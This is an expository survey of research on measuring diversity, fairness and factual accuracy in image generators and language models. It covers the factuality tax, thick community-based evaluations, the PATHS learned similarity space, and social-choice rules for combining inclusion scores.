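Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to propose historical events and groups of participants, and to identify from Wikipedia passages which races or genders took part. The test has 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two annotators checked 130 of them and found about 93 percent of the labels correct. The researchers then prompted two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, to depict the participants, with and without an added request for diversity. They used FairFace, an image classifier, to sort the faces into seven races or two genders.

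One of their scores is the share of the seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Another measures how many more groups appear in the picture than took part in the event. The table gives DALL-E 3's results on race, with the second score converted into a number of groups.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Racial groups correctly included or left out | Extra racial groups per picture |
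|---|---|---|
| No mention of diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| People "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| A reminder that anyone can have the role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups", plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| The reminder, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a "factuality tax". It was smaller for Stable Diffusion, whose score fell from 63.7 percent to 60.8 or 58.6 percent, depending on the request. DALL-E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7 percent of cases, and accuracy fell in nearly two-thirds of those but not in the rest. The pictures were also quite inaccurate even without a request for diversity, although some of the errors may come from FairFace.

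The last two rows of the table show the researchers' remedy, in which a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the event and adds the relevant facts to the request. This made the pictures more accurate than they were without any request for diversity. However, the comparison favors the remedy because the researchers compiled the correct answers using the same method of searching Wikipedia.

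Such a test also requires data on who was there. *Synthetic History* (2025), a benchmark of generated pictures of the past, could not establish a factual baseline for the general activities and broad periods it covers. It uses a language model's estimates instead and describes them as a coarse approximation. Even with perfect records, the score counts every demographic error equally. A Black Viking and a Black Wehrmacht soldier would each add one racial group too many, but many people would find the image of the soldier far more offensive because the Nazi regime persecuted Black people.

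### Later tests of image generators

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested for both too little and too much diversity in *Beyond Overcorrection*. A third of their 60 prompts, such as "CEO" and "farmer", left gender and race open. The others, such as "pope" and "Maasai person", implied a gender or race. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine models. Most models showed too narrow a range of people when the prompt left gender and race open, but nearly all of them rarely added people who did not fit the prompt. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range, but was also the most prone to adding people who did not fit.

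Friedrich and colleagues then had a language model decide which attributes each prompt left open and rewrite the prompt to match. With this change, Stable Diffusion 3.5 did better than Firefly at both including the expected range of people and leaving out those who did not fit. This suggests that the conflict between diversity and accuracy came largely from applying one instruction to every prompt. However, *FairImagen*, which introduced another method for reducing bias in October 2025, reports that its method still added women to historically male roles.

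Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved that a trade-off exists between two scores. One is accuracy, *a*, and the other is how evenly a model's answers are spread over *k* groups, from 0 for always naming the same group to 1 for naming all groups equally often. The evenness score cannot exceed

*g*(*a*) = −[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

If a model chooses between "male" and "female" and is right 90 percent of the time, its evenness score can be at most 0.47, because a model that usually gives the one correct answer can't vary its answers much. Under this formula, a model can still be both accurate about statistics and even-handed about individuals, which is what Huang and colleagues want. They test the two separately, for example by asking which group has the highest crime rate and then which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted.

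In the factual test for image generators, the generator must produce a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest value of a statistic. If the statistic is the crime rate, the generator gets credit for portraying someone from the group with the highest rate. Even if the statistic is correct, a picture of one person representing crime is hard to distinguish from a stereotype.

*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) questions the idea of a tax more directly. Many participants in its user study worried that diversity would conflict with the facts, but some preferred the more diverse pictures because they seemed truer to the subject. One participant liked a diverse crowd worshiping Jesus because it matched their own experience of who worships. The paper concludes that authentic diversity depends more on context than on a strict choice between diversity and factuality. The example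 also shows that a prompt may have more than one reasonable reference population, since the crowd could be people in first-century Judea or Christians today.

### Thick evaluations

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge pictures of their own cultures. They built on earlier studies that had done the same, but also examined how people reach their judgments. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, while a thick description is that they were signaling to somebody. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of image generators are thin, because they check physical features such as skin tone and leave out what those features mean to the people concerned.

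The researchers worked with 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local partners helped choose participants who differed in ways that matter in each country. Each participant wrote prompts about familiar people and places, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Participants commented individually on the pictures an image generator produced, then discussed them in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation", and they grouped the participants' judgments under five headings.

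| Heading | What participants judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a known object looks right | The generator could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to the right region or subculture | A sari that looked northern Indian, not Marathi |
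| Coherence | Whether the parts fit together and people behave as they would there | Chinese-looking lanterns at a Sinhalese new year; boating at a Sikh temple |
| Connotation | What the picture suggests about the people in it | Pakistani men who all have beards, which recalls a Western stereotype |

A count by gender or ethnicity would miss most of these problems. One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women at a press club who wore jewelry and looked as if they were at a picnic, because women go there to protest. Changing the number of women would not fix that picture. Another participant said some pictures looked like Pakistan in the 1970s. Participants could not always explain their objections and sometimes said only that a picture had a certain "vibe".

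But some of their complaints were about numbers. The man who objected to the beards pointed out that many Pakistani men don't have one, and complained that a group of pictures contained no women. An annotator could check both points in minutes. But without the participants, a researcher with a standard list of races and genders would probably not have known that beards were worth counting.

Participants also knew which differences count as diversity where they live. One from Kashmir said that showing Muslim women may add diversity in Western countries, but that Muslims are the majority where she lives. For her, a diverse set of images would include non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs. Whether a picture of a woman in a hijab makes a set more diverse could therefore depend on where the set is shown.

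Qadri and colleagues consider thin measures suitable for questions such as whether the Lotus Tower has the right shape, but they want developers to combine them with workshops and other qualitative methods. They also want communities to help design the measures instead of filling in scales chosen by researchers.

### When a model should treat groups differently

The tension in the Gemini episode also exists in text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) mentions that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that the paper reviewed, 32 were based on treating all groups the same. Many of these use the name-swapping test, which changes the group in a question and counts any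 change in the answer as bias.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer is to distinguish between two groups, and in the other half it is to treat them alike. Four benchmarks concern facts. One question is whether a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop can safely refuse only the cap. The other four benchmarks depend on values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

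They use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of the 1,000 questions calling for a distinction that the model gets right. *Contextual awareness* shows whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *E*)

Here *A* is the number of correct distinctions, and *E* is the number of times the model singles out one group when it should treat both alike. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that makes every correct distinction but also singles out a group in all the remaining questions scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

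They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness tests, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences improved difference awareness but reduced contextual awareness. As with the image generators, no single instruction worked for every question.

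The models are now old, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in conversation. The benchmarks about values are also open to dispute. In one of them, the correct answer is to make greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented, which opponents of affirmative action would reject. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that match their values and not to average across them. The factual benchmarks avoid this objection and are enough to show that a model can do well on standard fairness tests by ignoring differences that matter.

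### What thick evaluation costs and what counts still catch

Workshops are slow and expensive. Qadri and colleagues needed local partners, translation and four-hour meetings to collect the views of 37 people, while Friedrich and colleagues used software to classify 6,000 pictures from each generator. An outsider can repeat a count and challenge the result, but a second workshop with other participants might raise different complaints, and it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the pictures or the participants. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method does not scale well and do not claim that their results apply elsewhere. They also leave open how developers should use the results to improve a system.

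Members of a community may also disagree, so a company that asked "the community" would still have to decide whose view to follow. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant thought that pictures should show traditional clothes because only a small minority of women dress otherwise. Another replied that at least one picture in four could show a more modern woman. A third said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures of Pakistan, while the people in the room wanted pictures to show stray cats and electricity poles.

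Disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who needs a single verdict, and numerical scores do not solve it, because combining raters' answers can hide the disagreement. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports that, in work on labeling text, Black annotators agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did. A dataset that recorded only the majority label would hide this difference, while a workshop at least records the reasons on each side.

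The two methods can also support each other. For example, a workshop can identify something that an auditor then counts across thousands of pictures. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, suggests that reducing a contested idea to a category is acceptable when the category has a limited scope and a documented rationale, the record preserves known disagreement, and the people affected can appeal or seek a revision. A count of how often women appear at work in pictures of construction workers could meet these conditions. A general score for "respectful representation" would meet them less easily, because people disagree about what it covers and cannot always put their objections into words. Even a good category may need revision. An Indian participant said that covering one's head used to be part of Punjabi culture but no longer is, so a checklist from her grandmother's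 time would now give the wrong result.

Counts by group remain the best way to detect that people are missing, which was the more common failure in the tests by Friedrich and colleagues. They can also show that a cast is historically wrong if the record is good enough, and they work better than individual judgment when an imbalance is moderate. Suppose a generator draws men in 60 percent of its pictures of doctors. Someone who looks at 20 pictures has about a one in four chance of seeing at least as many women as men, in which case they would have no reason to complain. Counting across 6,000 pictures would make the imbalance unmistakable.

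## Measures learned from people's own judgments

Workshops can reveal what a head count misses, but a search engine cannot hold a workshop for every query. In 2020, Denton and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a model learns from people's own judgments of what represents them and applies those judgments to new pictures. Their short paper reports no experiments. Four years later, a group that included three of the same researchers tested a related method, but asked people a different question.

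### The 2020 proposal

Denton and colleagues propose recruiting raters with varied identities, which the raters describe themselves. Each rater picks pictures that represent some aspect of their identity well, then pictures that represent the same aspect poorly. Nobody has to decide the race or gender of the people in the pictures. A model is trained to map pictures to points in a space, with those that represent a rater well close together and the others farther away. Search software then favors sets of pictures that are spread out in this space.

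Suppose there are three pictures. Picture A shows a wheelchair user in an office, B shows a wheelchair user on a beach, and C shows an office worker standing at a desk. An ordinary image model might place A and C only 0.5 apart because both show offices, and place B at a distance of 1.2 from each of them. A rater who uses a wheelchair says that A and B represent her well and C does not. The triplet loss, a standard tool for learning from comparisons, turns her answer into a penalty on the model:

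loss = max(0, *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + *m*)

Here *d* is the distance between two pictures, and *m* is the margin by which C should be farther from A than B is. With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over many such triplets. If A and B end up 0.5 apart and C is 1.2 from both, the penalty is zero.

The determinantal point process then chooses the set using a table of similarities between pictures. If each picture is an arrow of length 1, two pictures at distance *d* have a similarity of *s* = 1 − *d*²/2, which is 0.875 for a distance of 0.5 and 0.28 for a distance of 1.2. The determinant of a pair's table is 1 − *s*², so it is small for similar pictures. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives the chance of choosing a set of a fixed size as its determinant divided by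 the sum of the determinants of all sets of that size.

| Pair | Determinant before training | Chance of selection before training | Determinant after training | Chance of selection after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two wheelchair users) | 0.92 | 44% | 0.23 | 11% |
| A and C (two offices) | 0.23 | 11% | 0.92 | 44% |
| B and C | 0.92 | 44% | 0.92 | 44% |

Before training, the process rarely picks the two offices together, but after training it rarely picks the two wheelchair users together. In a larger pool, this leaves room for pictures that represent other people. The same calculation works for larger sets. *DiverseFlow* (2025) explains that the determinant is the squared volume of the shape the arrows span, so arrows pointing in similar directions give a small determinant. In an example from *Determinantal Point Processes in the Flat Limit* (2021), three items close together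 have a determinant of 0.18, and three farther apart have one of 0.98.

A spread-out set of pictures may still fail to represent people. If every rater rejected a picture, training could push it far from all the others, and a process that selects for spread would then favor it. A developer would need to check separately that each picture represents somebody.

Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could still be reductive or harmful, because it learns visual signs of race, gender and other social categories even without labels. They leave open how to phrase the question for raters, which raters would make up a diverse group, and how far each rater needs to feel represented. They also note that crowdsourcing platforms supply many raters cheaply but do not guarantee that they are diverse, while a small, carefully chosen pool may not provide enough judgments.

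### How PATHS works

*Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes PATHS, or "Perception-Aligned Text-derived Human representation Space", to avoid two problems in measuring the diversity of people in images. Measuring only skin tone and gender leaves out disability, age, dress and much else, while measuring all visual variety counts a change of background or lighting as diversity. In PATHS, a portrait of Isaac Newton under a tree should be close to one of Gottfried Leibniz at a desk. A picture of the mathematician Katherine Johnson at a desk should be far from the picture of Leibniz, despite the similar setting.

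The researchers started with CoCa, a model trained on pictures and text. It represents each picture or phrase as 1,408 numbers, which are coordinates in a space where pictures tend to be near phrases that describe them. The researchers changed this space in three steps.

The first step was to keep only information about people. Eighteen experts on diversity, fairness and responsible AI agreed to prioritize gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and perceived sexual orientation. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then generated 100 nouns for people, such as "bride", and adjectives such as "Buddhist" and "gender-fluid". The researchers combined every adjective with every noun and ran the phrases through CoCa. Phrases with the same noun, such as "Buddhist bride" and "elderly bride", differ only in the adjective. The researchers could therefore use principal component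 analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and needs no labeled pictures, to extract 12 directions that capture differences between people.

Next, they added locations to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", and removed three directions associated with background. They tested the result with simple classifiers, where a score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On tasks about people, such as distinguishing female from male doctors, removing the directions lowered the score from 97 to 91. On other tasks, such as distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes, the score fell from 96 to 80, which is still well above guessing, so a good deal of unwanted information remained.

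For the third step, the researchers hired eight annotators, two each in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines. For each of 30,000 triplets of pictures, one annotator per country chose the person who looked most different from the other two. If all four chose the same picture, the researchers treated the other two as the most similar pair. They then used a triplet loss to train a 12-by-12 matrix that reshapes the space to fit these judgments.

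For the final ranking, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the determinantal point process with a simpler method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks nine pictures from 100 candidates, one at a time, always taking the one with the highest score:

score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × average distance from the pictures already chosen

Relevance is a picture's average similarity to the ten top-ranked pictures, and α is the weight on diversity.

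### Results

The researchers tested PATHS on two collections. Occupations contains Google Images results for 96 jobs, and many of them are clip art or show people only in a small part of the frame. Diverse People contains results for 100 queries that mostly return close-ups of people, such as "handsome man". The researchers added results for more specific searches, such as "handsome elderly man", to make sure varied candidates were available.

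Annotators compared each method's nine pictures with the nine that ranked highest on relevance alone, and judged which set represented people more diversely. For α = 0.5, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the method's set more diverse minus the percentage in which they judged it less diverse. Some values in the paper's appendix differ from these by at most half a percentage point.

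| Method | Occupations | Diverse People |
|---|---|---|
| PATHS | +57.4% | +53.6% |
| PATHS without the human judgments | +28.2% | +52.2% |
| Skin tone and gender expression | +31.1% | +42.1% |
| General visual variety (unmodified CoCa) | −30.6% | +55.6% |
| Random variation | +4.2% | +23.8% |

General visual variety worked well when nearly every picture showed a person, but it made the Occupations results less diverse because it favored differences unrelated to people. The baseline that used skin tone and gender was too narrow. For the query "bride", it brought up a Black bride surrounded by her wedding party, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that its gender component also brought up pictures with more men. PATHS promoted a bride in traditional Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair. A developer could have switched off the gender component for "bride", but only after noticing the problem,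 and would still have needed a way to find the bride in a wheelchair.

The contribution of the human judgments is less clear. On Occupations, they seem to double the gain over undiversified results. But when annotators compared PATHS directly with the version that lacked human judgments, PATHS led by only 0.8 points on Occupations and 1.3 on Diverse People. With α raised to 0.7, the version without human judgments had a higher average gain over undiversified results, 64.1 percent against 60.2 percent. Much of the improvement over older methods may therefore come from the experts' list and from what CoCa had learned about language.

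The alignment step also fit the judgments poorly. The researchers counted a triplet as correct only if the model reproduced every similarity ordering implied by the four votes. By that standard, PATHS was wrong on 66.4 percent of the triplets set aside for testing. Random guessing would be wrong on 67 to 83 percent, depending on how many triplets require a complete ordering of the three similarities. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully capture the annotators' preferences and that this error rate is a poor predictor of the final ranking's quality.

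The evaluation favors PATHS in two ways. The extra searches in Diverse People mostly covered attributes that the expert group had prioritized, and PATHS used the same group's list. The annotators who judged the results came from the same pool of eight who had supplied the training judgments. Even random variation gained 23.8 percent on Diverse People, so part of every method's gain there comes from departing from a uniform starting set. Still, PATHS also beat the skin-tone and gender baseline in direct comparisons, by 33.5 points on Occupations and 13.6 on Diverse People.

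### What the annotators noticed

A learned measure can show which differences matter most to the people who trained it. Srinivasan and colleagues assembled 100 triplets in which, according to classifiers, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. The annotators chose the person with the different gender expression in 81 triplets and the person with the different skin tone in 11. Earlier methods had often given the two attributes equal weight. However, the result may depend on the size of the differences, since a slight difference in skin tone is easy to overlook.

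Clothing could have an even stronger effect. In 12 triplets with one person in a hijab and two people in Western dress, annotators in all four countries consistently picked the person in the hijab. In two more triplets that set a hijab against a difference in skin tone, seven of the eight votes went to the woman in the hijab. PATHS was the only method that gave her picture the largest increase in diversity both times, but two triplets are very little evidence.

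The annotators may simply have picked whoever departed from their idea of a normal person. Muslims are a minority in all four of their countries, and annotators in Pakistan might have weighted a hijab differently. Unlike a normic measure, however, PATHS does not name a dominant group, because its distances work in both directions. If most of the pictures already chosen showed women in hijabs, the same distance would favor a bareheaded woman.

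PATHS still has to pick its first picture by relevance, because there are no earlier pictures to compare it with. That favors a picture much like the search engine's top ten, and later pictures score higher for differing from it. If the search engine's typical bride is a slim white woman in a white dress, PATHS measures how much other pictures differ from her.

The weight given to each kind of difference also matters, because a set of nine pictures cannot include them all. If diversity matters because some differences govern access to power, as Mitchell's group holds, the most visible differences do not necessarily deserve the most weight. Many disabilities are invisible in a photograph, and annotators can recognize religion only when people show it through their dress or surroundings.

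*A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) provides much more evidence that similarity depends on the viewer. It uses 638,180 judgments from 1,645 people, who each saw three faces at a time and picked the odd one out. From these choices alone, a model learned 22 continuous dimensions. Several matched familiar categories, including "male", "female", "black", "white" and "east asian", although people had judged only similarity and the model had no such labels. The dimensions also reflected other people's ratings of how typical a face was of its race or gender.

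The model also learned how much weight each annotator gave to each dimension. With the right annotator's weights, it predicted 61.7 percent of judgments about new faces, compared with 52.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the annotators. Given one annotator from each of two nationality or regional ancestry groups, a classifier using these weights could tell which was which 86 to 88 percent of the time. Eight annotators in four countries are therefore a narrow basis for a general measure of how people see each other.

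### What people mean when they call a group diverse

In the final test of PATHS, annotators judged which set was more diverse without being given a specific concept of diversity. Surveys suggest that people combine several concepts. *People use both heterogeneity and minority representation to evaluate diversity* (Abascal, Xu and Baldassarri, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,803 American adults read descriptions of neighborhoods with different racial make-ups and rated their diversity on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the most evenly mixed neighborhoods about 1.06 points more diverse than the least mixed, which fits balanced diversity. They also rated neighborhoods 0.15 to 0.23 points higher when the largest group was Latino, Asian or Black instead of white, which fits normic diversity.

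These averages hide disagreement. Latino, Asian and Black participants rated neighborhoods about 0.3 points more diverse when their own group was the largest than when white people were. White participants' ratings did not depend, on average, on which group was largest, but those with conservative views on diversity-related policies rated mostly white neighborhoods as more diverse than mostly Black ones. A measure trained on such ratings would depend on who took part.

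Judgments also depend on the reference population people have in mind. Geerling and Chen (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Individual Targets' Perceived Contributions to Group Diversity*, asked Americans how much various people would add to the diversity of a group of elementary school teachers. Participants thought white women would add more if white men dominated the group than if white women did, even though white women dominate the profession nationally. In a further experiment, instructions meant to make participants consider only the group or only the profession had no effect on their ratings. A developer may therefore be unable to control which reference population raters use just by telling them which one to consider.

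Even when people are asked about diversity in a single attribute, other attributes can influence their answers. *A field study of the impacts of workplace diversity on the recruitment* cites an experiment in which people compared groups of faces with equal numbers of men and women. They rated the groups with more racial minorities as more diverse in gender.

### Looking different and feeling represented

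The 2020 proposal would have avoided some of these problems because raters would have judged how well pictures represented their own identities, whereas PATHS asked annotators to compare strangers. PATHS could promote a picture of a bride in a wheelchair who looks miserable and neglected, because she may seem very different from other brides. A wheelchair user might say that the picture represents her badly, and the 2020 method would then move it away from the pictures she likes.

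Measuring visible difference can also favor the most traditional image of a culture. In one test, annotators compared pictures of a bride in a white dress, a Chinese bride in a white dress and a Chinese bride in traditional dress. They judged the last one the most different, and PATHS gave it the largest boost. Many Chinese women marry in white, but pictures of them would count less toward diversity. Participants in the South Asian workshops run by Qadri and colleagues disagreed about how often pictures should show traditional clothes, and a measure of visible difference can't account for that disagreement.

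Still, asking whether people feel represented would not remove the influence of stereotypes. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) often valued diversity, but many defaulted to culturally familiar or stereotypical people when describing the pictures they expected. Raters may have similar expectations of how their own group should look. The 2020 method would also need far more raters than PATHS did, because a group can influence the space only if enough of its members take part.

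### Later work

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that open-ended questions about diversity can be unreliable. They built pairs of image sets so that one set varied more than the other in a particular attribute, such as the color of apples. When raters were not told the attribute, they gave the intended answer for only 30 percent of the pairs with four pictures per set, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised the figure to 82.5 percent. With eight pictures per set, naming the attribute produced the intended answer for only 53.3 percent of pairs. This rose to 77.9 percent when raters also counted the different kinds they saw.

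Raters may have noticed real differences in some other attribute, so the low figure does not show that they failed to see diversity. The study also used objects, food and nature, not people. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants one particular kind of diversity should name it, which would again require the list of attributes that PATHS was meant to avoid.

One way around this is to let users choose which attributes should vary. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that does this. The tool matched users' wishes better than automatic diversification did, especially for pictures of cars and doctors. This approach suits someone designing a poster better than it suits a public search engine, where one person's choice of attributes would not settle what everyone else should see.

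Many developers of image generators still rely on fixed categories. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a classifier counted 12 white and 4 Latino people in 16 pictures of a bookkeeper before training, and a mix of five racial groups afterward. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used human raters to check its classifiers, but the raters judged which image showed more diversity in "race and gender". Their answers could confirm or correct the classifiers' counts, but could not add an attribute the researchers had left out.

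Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, came closer to the spirit of the 2020 proposal, although they studied objects instead of people. They held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, and turned the discussions into checklists. For a guide cane, the checklist requires white sections and rules out curved handles, because participants did not want it confused with a walking stick. A checklist that GPT-4o wrote for a braille notetaker included a screen, which a blind user could not see.

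Participants can read and dispute these criteria because they are written in words, unlike the 12 numbers in PATHS. GPT-4o could also apply the criteria to new pictures, and it agreed with a human's verdict on 78 to 88 percent of them, depending on the object. It was usually too lenient. The human judge accepted none of the 50 pictures of a Kerala racing boat, while the model accepted 17 percent.

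The participants disagreed about a third of the pictures they saw in the workshops. Johnson and colleagues compared their checklists with the majority view and left out the most disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this is a value judgment. The finished checklist does not show that the participants disagreed about the tape.

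## Combining many scores into one

Checklists, ratings and comparisons of attributes often produce several scores for the same picture. Choosing between sets of pictures requires combining these scores into a single number, and Mitchell and colleagues turn to social choice theory for this step. Their main aggregation rules are the average, the minimum and the geometric mean.

### The diversity score

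Mitchell and colleagues start with a presence score for each attribute *a*, such as "woman" or "over 60". The user sets a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* for the attribute's share of a picture, film or set *x*. A function *f* then measures how well the actual share fits the bounds:

presence(*a*, *x*) = *f*(share of *a* in *x*, *l*, *u*)

In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the share reaches the lower bound and 0 if it does not. The diversity score combines the presence scores of all the attributes the user has chosen:

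diversity(*x*) = *g*(presence(*a*, *x*), for every chosen *a*)

Here *g* can be the average, the minimum or the maximum.

Suppose a film has ten main actors, of whom five are women, two have dark skin and one is over 60. The user wants at least 40 percent women, 30 percent people with dark skin and 10 percent people over 60. The presence scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the film's diversity is 0.67 by the average, 0 by the minimum and 1 by the maximum. If the user gives partial credit, the score for dark skin rises to 0.67 (20 percent out of the desired 30), which makes the average 0.89 and the minimum 0.67.

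Mitchell and colleagues mention that a lower bound could implement the four-fifths rule or match a group's share of the population. The diversity score can therefore include something close to demographic parity, as a target that the user sets before any rule combines the results.

### A search for "scientist"

The inclusion score depends on who is looking. Each person in a picture gets a relevance score from 0 to 1 for the search, and a representativeness score from −1 to 1 for each of the viewer's attributes. If a picture shows only one person, its inclusion score for an attribute can be the product of the two:

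inclusion = relevance × representativeness

A score near 1 means the picture represents the viewer well in that respect, and a score near 0 means there is little or no match. A score near −1 means the viewer finds the picture stereotypical.

In Mitchell and colleagues' worked example, a 70-year-old woman searches for pictures of a "scientist". Her skin is type 6, the darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The software has to choose two of three pictures, all fully relevant. The gender score is 1 for a match. The skin score is 1 minus the difference in skin type divided by 6, and the age score is 1 minus the difference in age divided by 100. (The age formula in the paper's text omits "1 minus" and would reward a larger gap, but the worked scores include it.)

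| Picture | Person shown | Gender score | Skin score | Age score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman aged 31, skin type 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Woman aged 23, skin type 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Woman aged 47, skin type 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Each pair of pictures has six scores, which the three rules combine in different ways:

- The average, which Mitchell and colleagues call "utilitarian", adds the scores and divides by their number.
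- Maximin, or "egalitarian" inclusivity, compares the lowest score in each pair. If these are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on.
- Nash inclusivity takes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. It is named after John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems multiplies the parties' gains.

| Pair | Average | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
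| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | **0.53** | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | **0.79** | 0.50 | **0.76** |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Pictures 1 and 3 score highest under the average and Nash, while pictures 1 and 2 score highest under maximin. Picture 3 has the best age score but the lowest skin score, and under maximin a good match in age cannot make up for a poor one in skin type. Every pair consists of two women, so a set can score well on inclusion for this viewer without being diverse by gender.

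Each rule has familiar weaknesses. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that the utilitarian sum is the same whether everyone has a welfare of 0.5 or half the people have 1 and the other half 0. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reports that critics of maximin object to its favoring the slightest gain for the worst-off person even when everyone else loses a lot.

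*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the geometric mean, which the Nash rule uses, reduces the influence of people with very high scores. Mitchell and colleagues call the Nash rule a mix of the average and minimum rules because it rises with both, but with three or more scores, the geometric mean can fall even when the average and minimum both rise. For example, the scores (0.31, 0.31, 0.9) have a higher average and a higher minimum than (0.3, 0.6, 0.6), but a lower geometric mean (0.44 against 0.48).

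### How the age scale affects the choice

One could divide the age difference by 50 instead of 100, on the grounds that people half a century apart have little in common as far as age goes. Mitchell and colleagues do not try this, but the age scores would then be 0.22, 0.06 and 0.54. The lowest score would be 0.06 for pictures 1 and 2 and 0.22 for pictures 1 and 3, so maximin would switch to pictures 1 and 3, even though nothing about the viewer or the scientists has changed.

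The other rules are sensitive to the scale too, as a divisor of 150 shows:

| Age difference divided by | Average favors | Maximin favors | Nash favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 100 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 150 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

All three rules agree when the divisor is 50 or 150. The divisor affects the result because it determines how much a year of age counts relative to a step in skin type. One step in skin type counts as much as 8 years of age with a divisor of 50, about 17 with 100, and 25 with 150.

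The scales also have different minimum scores. A picture of a man would score 0 for gender, but the largest possible difference in skin type, from 1 to 6, still scores 0.17. Maximin and Nash therefore penalize a gender mismatch more than any skin type mismatch, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

Amartya Sen's response to Arrow's theorem helps to explain these reversals. Sen added information about welfare to people's rankings, using a number to represent each person's welfare under each option. An assumption about comparability specifies which changes to these numbers preserve the underlying information, as converting lengths from inches to centimeters does. A rule is consistent with the assumption only if none of these changes can alter its ranking of the options.

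Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, match the main assumptions to rules:

| What one can compare | Changes that leave the information intact | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Levels: who is worse off than whom | Any transformation that preserves order, if it is the same for everyone | Maximin |
| Gains and losses between people | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor, and adding a separate constant for each person | Sum or average |
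| Gains and losses within each person's life only | Multiplying by a separate factor and adding a separate constant for each person | Nash, with gains measured from a fixed baseline |
| Both levels and gains between people | Multiplying by the same factor and adding the same constant for everyone | Average, adjusted for inequality |

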